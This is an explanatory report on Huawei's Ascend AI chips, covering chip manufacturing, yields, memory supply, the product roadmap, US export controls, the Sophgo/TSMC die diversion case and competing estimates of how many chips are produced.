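# Huawei's Ascend AI chips: how many are made and how they compare with Nvidia's

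## The Ascend chips and how an AI chip is made

Ascend is a line of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips for data centres, designed by Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. The chips do the arithmetic for training AI models and for running them afterwards, which is called inference. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, but the United States limits what it may sell in China, so Ascend has become the main Chinese alternative. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, traced the line back to the Ascend 310 of 2018 and the Ascend 910 of 2019 in his keynote speech on the company's chip plans, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The models that matter now are the 910B and 910C, the 950 series that followed in 2026, and the successors that Huawei has announced up to 2029.

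Huawei designs its Ascend chips, but other companies do most of the manufacturing, and how many get made depends on how that manufacturing works.

### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A contract chipmaker prints many copies of the same circuit on the wafer, cuts it up and tests the pieces. Each piece is called a die, and the logic die is the one that does the computing. Properly, a chip, or unit, is the finished package of logic dies and memory, but people also use "chip" for a bare die, which causes a lot of confusion in the Ascend numbers. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's dies, once made Huawei's too. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes them.

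The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology, and it determines how many transistors fit into a given area. Node names such as "7 nm" no longer measure anything on the chip. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and expects the next one, N+4, to add only about 20%. SMIC cannot buy the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. With older machines, it has to print a fine pattern in several exposures, and each extra exposure slows production and adds a chance of error.

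Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If fatal defects land at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area A that escape them is roughly e^(−DA). At an illustrative rate of one fatal defect per 10 cm², which is not an estimate for SMIC, a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C, has a yield of about 51%, and a 400 mm² die, the size in the 950, about 67%. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, about 140 compared with 80 after allowing for the space lost at its round edge. One wafer therefore gives about 41 working large dies or 94 working small ones, enough for 20 or 47 chips at two dies per chip. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies for the 950, the generation in which it came to depend much more on SMIC.

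A die with a defect can sometimes still be used. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia builds spare parts into its designs and blows electrical fuses to switch off a faulty section, leaving a somewhat slower chip that it can still sell. Nearly all designers of advanced chips do something similar. A yield figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of a die the maker will switch off and still count the die as good.

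The other main component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies stacked to fit a lot of capacity into a small area. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea are leading suppliers, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is still building up its output. In packaging, the last stage, an assembler places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between them over thousands of very short connections. No single logic die can be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in a package add more dies. Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because a failed package can waste good logic dies and memory.

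All of this reduces to one rule:

**finished chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), × packaging yield**

Suppose a company has 1 million good dies and 2.4 million memory stacks, and each chip needs two dies and eight stacks. The dies are enough for 500,000 chips, but the memory is enough for only 300,000. If 90% of the assembled packages work, the company gets 270,000 chips and has 400,000 dies left over. Another 100,000 wafers would not increase output without more memory, but another 8,000 stacks would add 900 chips.

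Two further things complicate applying the rule to Huawei. First, dies and memory can be stored, so a company that has stockpiled them can finish more chips in a year than its suppliers' output for that year would allow. Second, memory is not interchangeable between models. According to Epoch AI, the Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the end of 2024 suits the 910C but does not fit the newer 950DT. The rule therefore has to be applied to each model separately and the results added up.

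### The product line

The table gives peak speed in PFLOPS, or thousand trillion operations per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The FP4 format uses 4 bits and FP8 uses 8, while older chips mainly use 16. Dates from 2027 on are Huawei's plans as of September 2026.

| Chip | Date | Logic dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
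| 910B | by 2023 | one | about 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | about 0.4 (16-bit) |
| 910C | Q1 2025 | two of about 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 (16-bit) |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | two of about 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | two of about 400 mm² | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | – | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2 (FP8), 4 (FP4) |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | – | – | – | about 8 (FP4), inferred |
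| 970 | Q4 2028 | – | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 (FP8), 8 (FP4) |

These entries vary in reliability. Xu gave the speeds of the 950, 960 and 970 in the keynote, along with the 950DT's memory. The die sizes come from Epoch AI. The 910C's speed is calculated from Xu's figure of 300 PFLOPS for a machine with 384 of the chips, which works out to 0.78 PFLOPS each. This is presumably for 16-bit arithmetic, since Xu presented FP8 as new with the 950. The 910B row is the least reliable because it is half the 910C's figures, based on the 910C joining two dies of the 910B's kind.

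The text of Xu's speech doesn't give memory figures for the 950PR and the 970, but they appear in *Huawei Connect 2025*, notes on the same event by the market research firm Forrester. Forrester also lists 288 GB for the 960. This matches the keynote, in which Xu promised 4,460 TB of memory for a machine of 15,488 chips, or 288 GB per chip. Xu said the 960 would have twice the 950's memory bandwidth, while Forrester lists 9.6 TB/s, which is 2.4 times the 950DT's. Forrester's figure seems to be right, because ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gave the same one a year later.

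These numbers don't match Xu's claim that all the new chips would have more memory than their predecessors and twice the bandwidth. The 950PR has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C and half its bandwidth, and the 970 is planned to stay at 288 GB with 50% more bandwidth than its predecessor.

The figures in the speed column also aren't directly comparable, because the 910C's 0.8 PFLOPS is for 16-bit numbers and the 950's 1 PFLOPS is for 8-bit numbers. Chips usually run about twice as fast each time the numbers halve in length, so in 16-bit work the 950 would reach only about 0.5 PFLOPS, less than the chip it replaces. Its smaller area of logic silicon, 800 mm² compared with the 910C's 1,330 mm², helps explain this. Huawei's gain comes from the shorter formats, so it benefits only customers whose models work well enough with them.

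### Why the 950 comes in two versions

The 950PR and 950DT share the same logic die but have different memory, because a language model answers a request in two stages with different bottlenecks. In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. It can use each piece of the model that it fetches from memory on many words together, so the bottleneck is arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token it must read the model's weights again, along with its stored notes on the text so far, so the bottleneck is memory bandwidth.

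If a model's weights take up 100 GB and the chip reads all of them for each token, the 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, needs about 63 milliseconds per token. It can therefore generate at most 16 tokens a second for any one user. The 950DT, at 4 TB/s, can generate at most 40. Both chips have the same peak computing speed, but neither would get near it when decoding for a few users at a time. Xu therefore assigned the PR to prefill and to recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, and the DT to decode and training.

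Huawei probably chose the PR's memory as much for supply reasons as for engineering ones. Epoch AI points out that at the start of 2026 CXMT made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips but had a lot of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. By using memory similar to LPDDR in the PR, Huawei could start volume production early in the year and save its scarce HBM for the DT, due in the fourth quarter, when CXMT should have more HBM available.

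Xu and Epoch AI disagree about whether the PR contains HBM. Xu called its memory, branded HiBL 1.0, a "low-cost HBM". Epoch AI believes it is closer to LPDDR, citing a purported photograph of the chip in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. It does not rule out that CXMT built a custom hybrid. The bandwidth supports Epoch AI's view, since the PR's 1.6 TB/s is half what the 910C gets from the same capacity of HBM. The answer affects every production estimate for 2026, because if the PR needs no HBM, the HBM shortage does not limit how many Huawei can build.

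### The roadmap and its revision

In September 2025 Xu promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. Slides that Huawei (2026) presented that April still listed the 960 for the end of 2027.

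Huawei changed the plan at its annual conference, Huawei Connect, in September 2026. David Wang, then the rotating chairman, split the 960 into two chips, as Huawei had done with the 950, and scheduled the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third (*China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). The 960DT, the training version, is now scheduled three quarters earlier than before (*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie, 2026). The 960PR specialises in FP4 arithmetic. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) put its FP4 speed at double what observers had expected. If they expected the 4 PFLOPS of the 2025 roadmap, the new figure is about 8 PFLOPS, as much as Huawei plans for the 970 a year later. The 970 is still due in 2028, and Huawei has now named its 2029 chip the Ascend 980. It wants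 the 980 to double the 970's performance, with a particular focus on data exchange between chips (*Huawei*, HardverFokusz.hu, 2026).

The 960's basic speed is unchanged despite its new date. In its press release for the conference, Huawei (2026) rated a machine with 4,096 of the new chips at 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 and 16,000 in FP4. That is about 2 PFLOPS per chip in FP8 and 4 in FP4, as Xu had said.

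Launching the 960DT earlier would also change less than it seems. It has twice the FP8 speed of the 950DT and needs exactly twice the memory, so a given supply of HBM yields the same total speed whichever chip Huawei builds. The 960DT doesn't appear to need less logic silicon for the same speed, either. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the dies for both chips on the same N+3 process, in which case most of the doubling has to come from larger dies or more of them. Customers would sooner get chips with more bandwidth and have fewer packages to wire together. Peddie reports that Huawei conceded at the conference that supply cannot keep up.

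In the longer run, Huawei is counting on a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic vertically to fit more transistors into an area than SMIC can print in one layer. Epoch AI gives 2030 as the year for the first Ascend chip that uses it.

### The export controls

Huawei depends on SMIC and CXMT because of American export controls. In May 2020 the US government barred chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American equipment to produce Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips, and of AI chips above certain thresholds of processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia stayed under the thresholds with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower interconnects. CSIS recounts that Chinese companies bought them in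 enormous numbers until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. Until then, China's AI companies could legally buy Nvidia chips of nearly full strength, which gave them a good reason not to choose Ascend.

In December 2024 a further rule cut off sales of HBM to China, including those by Samsung and SK Hynix. By then TSMC had made many Ascend dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they had ended up with Huawei despite the 2020 ban.

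## What teardowns and trade records show about the parts

### The Sophgo case

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart, found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's accelerator cards, the Atlas 300T A2. It had bought the card and sanded down the processor to examine the silicon, according to heise's *Surprise*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October, citing people familiar with the teardown of "at least one" device. Until then, the usual account was that SMIC made the dies for the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

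Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 cut-off, and Bloomberg pointed out that it put one in a laptop as late as 2023. A TSMC die in a Huawei product therefore did not by itself show that anyone had broken the rules. The die in the 910B was unlikely to be old stock, however, because it was linked to Sophgo. Two people told Reuters (The Japan Times, April 2025) that it matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. A letter from the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the Sophgo exports to 2023 and 2024, well after the cut-off.

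According to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024), TSMC told the US authorities what TechInsights had found and stopped all deliveries to Sophgo. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Both Chinese companies deny this. Sophgo said on its website that it had no connection with Huawei (TrendForce, *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole*, 2024), and it says it gave TSMC evidence of this (heise, *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US tightened the rules in 2020, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip".

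Huawei's statement could be literally true even if TSMC made the dies. If Sophgo placed the orders, Huawei did not itself produce anything through TSMC. Huawei had also never held a launch event for the 910B, although Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of them in 2023. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. A middleman could have resold Sophgo's dies without its knowledge, but that would not explain why a die made to Sophgo's order worked as the processor of an Ascend. CSIS also cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who told the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

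Sophgo had to order only the logic die from TSMC, not a whole Ascend chip. Tom's Hardware thought it impossible for Huawei to sneak so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary, but the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later described in general terms how such an order can get through. According to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS had told chipmakers to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order a die just under that number and have another company package it into something much faster. Contracts could also bar the chipmaker from studying the design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's speed from that file anyway. TSMC would then have had little information beyond what the customer told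 it.

### How many dies TSMC made

Estimates of the die bank, Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies, range from 2 million to 3 million. Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had more than 2 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, counted nearly 3 million that TSMC had made to the design Sophgo ordered. Reuters called these "chips", but they are single dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million.

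The table converts these die counts into 910Cs, which need two dies each. The last column adjusts for packaging yield, which industry sources told CSIS was roughly 75%.

| Dies | Who gives the count | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 2 million | officials speaking to CSIS | 1 million | 750,000 |
| more than 2.9 million | Patel and colleagues | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |
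| nearly 3 million | Heim, in The Japan Times | about 1.5 million | about 1.13 million |

The counts are consistent, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. The higher figures are probably closer to the true number, though it is unclear how independent Heim's count and SemiAnalysis's are. Those two counts also measure slightly different things, since Heim counted dies that TSMC made, which could include faulty ones, while SemiAnalysis describes dies that Huawei received and could use.

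Huawei could not have turned its whole stockpile of TSMC dies into 910Cs, because it had already used many of them in 910Bs, which take one die each. Converting the number of dies into 910Cs therefore gives an upper limit, and Huawei must have built fewer 910Cs than that from them.

### The 910C teardown

TechInsights (2025) said in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. The results became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Mezha, the memory was HBM2E, an older generation.

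In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but its account fits the rest of the evidence. Huawei had a large stock of 910B dies and was joining them in pairs, so it could have made the 910C without a second leak from TSMC.

A teardown is very good evidence of where a part came from. Each chipmaker's process produces its own dimensions and layers in the silicon, which an analyst can compare with known examples under a microscope. Opening one chip is enough to establish that Huawei used TSMC dies in some 910Cs.

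Teardowns of a few chips can't establish how many 910Cs contain dies from each manufacturer. If 30% of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies and TechInsights opened five chips picked at random, the chance that all five would contain TSMC dies is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Finding only TSMC dies in five chips would therefore not rule out a substantial SMIC share. Real samples are less representative than random ones because chips bought together may come from the same batch, and chips bought in the first months of production are more likely to contain stockpiled parts than those made later.

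The dies and memory in the chips TechInsights opened came from Taiwan and South Korea, but Patel and colleagues include dies from both Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC in their figures for Ascend production. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) therefore read too much into the teardown when he wrote that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea".

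### The memory stockpile

Huawei's foreign memory also came from a stockpile, though most of it was easier to buy. The US government had barred Huawei from buying HBM, but other Chinese companies could buy it until December 2024. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips and sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. CSIS's industry sources also named Samsung as the main supplier and thought shell companies might have been involved.

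According to SemiAnalysis, China acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM in total, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues say this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which works out to about eight stacks per chip. That matches the chip's specifications, which list 128 GB of memory in eight 16 GB stacks.

Chinese buyers had four months' warning of the restrictions on HBM. The plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put it into law in December. CSIS called the leak and delay "an egregious failure". The rule took effect on 2 December, but for certain items companies did not have to comply until 31 December, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, more than half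 of China's total. They also say Samsung's rush lasted a quarter, so some of the 7 million may have shipped before the announcement.

The stockpile of foreign memory is close to what the stockpiled TSMC dies would need. Each die needs about four stacks, in either a 910B or a 910C, so 2.9 million TSMC dies would take 11.6 million stacks. If Huawei got all 13 million, 1.4 million would be left for chips with SMIC dies, enough for 175,000 910Cs. With only 2 million TSMC dies, 5 million stacks would be left, enough for 625,000. Uncertainty about the number of TSMC dies therefore makes it uncertain how much foreign memory was left for SMIC dies, and so how many chips were made each year. Huawei probably got fewer than 13 million stacks, because that number covers all of China.

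SemiAnalysis also alleges that some HBM continued to reach China through intermediaries after the deadline. It believes the route it identified has closed, but thinks there could be others. Nobody has a reliable figure for this trade.

### The Foundry Rule

BIS responded to the diversion of dies with the January 2025 rule that explained the weakness in its earlier guidance. People usually call it the Foundry Rule (a foundry is a contract chipmaker). It reverses the burden of proof by requiring a foundry to presume that any logic die made at about 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry then needs a licence to export the die anywhere in the world unless an exception applies. A foundry knows the process node itself, but it had to rely on its customer for the chip's speed and final use.

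The original rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could also qualify if they had no Chinese parent company and agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies could attest to the finished product's transistor count. A company like Sophgo could not have qualified as a designer, and a foundry could no longer have sent it bare dies based only on the company's own description of them. CSIS still saw a risk that an approved designer might act as a front for Huawei because so much money was at stake.

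From May 2025 it was uncertain whether the rule was still in force. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced that May it would not enforce. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, warned BIS in his letter of August 2026 that foundries might conclude that the Foundry Rule had lapsed too. He did not name any that had, and wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following it. He asked BIS to confirm that they had to.

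BIS had been acting as if the rule were in force. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued that April, gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval. The agency settled the matter on 19 November 2026 with a new regulation, mainly about remote access to AI chips in data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the regulation formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on advanced chips. It also narrows the ways to avoid the Foundry Rule's presumption, depending on where a designer or its parent company is based.

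The new regulations mainly targeted the exception for approved packaging companies. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries to obtain advanced chips, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Within a day, TSMC ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence, two people told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Those customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips that don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new regulations.

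Another source told Reuters that, until then, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process. Huawei was not supposed to be among them, but the change may affect it indirectly. Patel and colleagues had argued that other Chinese companies' access to TSMC left more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascend. Designers who lose that access now have a reason to turn to SMIC, although CSIS's sources say Huawei has more influence there than any other customer.

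### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department has also been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The wafers TSMC made for Sophgo were worth roughly $500 million, according to the House committee's August 2026 letter, which cites SemiAnalysis, so the fine would be at least twice their value. That would be severe by past standards, since Seagate paid a record $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei with hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion, according to heise.

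There is no good evidence that TSMC has paid a fine. Notebookcheck wrote in 2025 that the company "got fined $1 billion", and Moolenaar wrote in December 2025 that the Commerce Department was "holding TSMC accountable". But Moolenaar was citing the April report of a possible fine, and his August 2026 letter still called the penalty "potential".

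## Estimates of how many Ascend chips are made

Huawei does not publish production figures for Ascend, and outside estimates for a single year differ by a factor of four. The lowest estimate for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department. He told Congress that June that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The highest came from the market research firm IDC, which estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000 within China, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

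The figures for 2026 are mostly plans and forecasts. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). In March 2026, two insiders gave a figure of 750,000 950PRs (RTHK, 2026). DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips, with Huawei accounting for more than half.

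| Year | Source | Date | What the source counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | chips Huawei could make | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | chips with TSMC or SMIC dies | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | September 2025 | dies, including inventory | up to 1 million, with about 300,000 910Cs |
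| 2025 | IDC, in The Decoder | 2026 | chips shipped in China | about 812,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | chips produced | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 910Cs using only Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | September 2025 | dies, including inventory | up to 1.6 million, with about 600,000 910Cs |
| 2026 | White House officials, quoted by the House Select Committee on China | December 2025 | capacity for 910Cs | "a few million" |
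| 2026 | insiders, in RTHK | March 2026 | planned shipments of the 950PR alone | 750,000 |
| 2026 | DIGITIMES | April 2026 | Huawei's share of Chinese high-end shipments | more than 1.06 million |
| 2026 | *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Epoch AI | – | chips Huawei expects to ship | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | chips produced, median estimate | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg's sources counted 1.6 million dies, while Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million chips. Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which comes to 1.6 million dies but 700,000 chips. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate all have two logic dies, so Huawei would need 3 million dies to build them, almost twice as many as Bloomberg's sources expected.

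The estimates for 2025 are closer when both are counted in chips rather than dies. If 300,000 910Cs took 600,000 of Bloomberg's 1 million dies, up to 400,000 were left for single-die chips such as the 910B. That makes up to 700,000 chips, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000. The estimates differ more on the mix of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated more than twice as many 910Cs, and its total would take about 1.46 million dies if the other chips were all 910Bs. For 2024, it estimated 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs.

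Three sources give a figure of about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, but they don't independently confirm one another. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's data in several places. IDC may have included less powerful cards, since it reports that Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, whereas DIGITIMES's growth rate implies only about 900,000 high-end ones.

Huawei's revenue is a better reason to doubt Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips. The company took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is about $9,400 per chip if Huawei sold 800,000, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. The revenue may include other parts of the systems Huawei sells, but probably not enough to make 200,000 plausible.

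### What SMIC's wafers could produce

CSIS published the numbers needed to work out how many 910Cs SMIC can make from a wafer. About 80 dies fit on one, and a source told CSIS that 20% of them were fully functional. With two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 75%, the calculation is:

**80 dies × 20% ÷ 2 × 75% = 6 finished chips per wafer**

SMIC had been processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and CSIS's sources said it was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025. It had enough lithography machines but lacked some American tools, such as those for etching and inspection. According to the sources, it got these from Chinese companies that had bought them legally and were not using them all. At six 910Cs per wafer, 50,000 wafers a month would yield 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year.

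That figure is an upper limit, because Huawei also needs SMIC's 7 nm process for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. By the same calculation, Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips would need about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month. That is 14% of the capacity SMIC already had and less than 6% of its target.

Kessler could still have been right about chips with Chinese-made dies. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers because small phone chips made more commercial sense while yields were poor. Their total also includes dies from the TSMC stockpile. If Kessler left those out, his estimate and SemiAnalysis's cover different sets of chips.

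The White House estimate of "a few million" 910Cs probably also describes logic capacity. It is close to the 3.6 million a year possible under CSIS's figures, but Huawei could not have obtained enough memory for that many chips. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than SemiAnalysis thinks China had acquired from abroad. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China also doubted that China could make the 910C domestically in large numbers.

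Both official figures came up in policy debates. Kessler gave his low figure in response to lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, but he also warned them against a false sense of security. The high estimate reportedly contributed to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

SMIC's capacity has probably grown since. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 within two years and two more plants dedicated to Huawei.

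New capacity takes a long time to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. On that estimate, a chip finished in December 2026 started as a wafer in April, so equipment installed over the summer would add nothing to the 2026 total.

### The dispute over yield

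In February 2025 the *Financial Times* cited two anonymous people who said that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%, which would double each wafer's output to 12 chips. CSIS's industry sources said the report was wrong and the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance, for which Huawei had few customers.

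SMIC's yield on phone chips can help test the 20% and 40% estimates of its yield on Ascend dies. CSIS put the phone-chip yield between 50% and 70%, and Epoch AI gives the area of one of these chips, the Kirin 9020, as 137 mm². Under the formula yield = e^(−DA), where D is defect density and A is die area, a 20% yield on the 665 mm² Ascend dies implies a 72% yield on the phone chips, just above CSIS's range. A 40% yield implies 83%. The test favours the 20% estimate, although CSIS may have got both of its figures from the same people.

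A yield of 20% is low but not absurd for such a large die. CSIS notes that when Nvidia moved its chips to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% were free of defects.

Later reports have been vaguer. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources called the yields underwhelming but said output had improved over the summer. In 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC still got substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC, but gave no percentage. These reports don't show whether SMIC has since reached 40%.

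The same formula shows how much Huawei stood to gain by shrinking its dies for the 950. A 20% yield at 665 mm² implies a defect density of ln(5) ÷ 665, or about one fatal defect per 4 cm². At that density the yield of a 400 mm² die is:

**e^(−400 × ln(5) ÷ 665) ≈ 38%**

About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get 53 working dies per wafer instead of 16. With two dies per chip and the same packaging yield, each wafer would produce 20 finished chips instead of six. At that rate, Huawei could build 750,000 950PRs a year from about 3,100 wafers a month.

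That may be too optimistic, because CSIS's 20% was for an older process, N+2, and SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3. N+3 prints finer patterns with the same kind of machines, so its defect density could well be higher.

### Why memory became the limit

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC was no longer limiting Ascend production. They thought Huawei had enough logic dies for 1.175 million chips that year but enough HBM for only 805,000. They expected the gap to widen in 2026, when logic capacity could support more than 5 million 910Cs and domestic HBM only about 300,000.

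The 5 million figure looks too high. At six chips per wafer, it would take about 69,000 wafers a month, more than the 60,000 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have for all its customers. SemiAnalysis must have assumed a better yield than CSIS did. But its argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a tenth of SMIC's expected capacity would have produced more logic dies than China had domestic HBM for.

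SemiAnalysis also noted that in trade talks China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that HBM limits production more than the other two do, though negotiators may leave out requests they expect the other side to refuse.

SemiAnalysis expected foreign HBM to run out around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend mainly on CXMT. It thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It therefore forecast that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025.

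CXMT makes a lot of memory, but very little of it is HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expected this to rise to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

The obstacles are partly technical. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of CXMT's memory dies for HBM3 are usable. HBM3 is one generation newer than the HBM2E in the 910C. Stacking the dies eight high has a yield of about 70%, which brings the overall yield to about 25%, and taller stacks are even harder to make.

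CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. It gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as from a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory very profitable. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push the company towards HBM anyway, so their projected increase in production is partly based on a forecast of Chinese policy.

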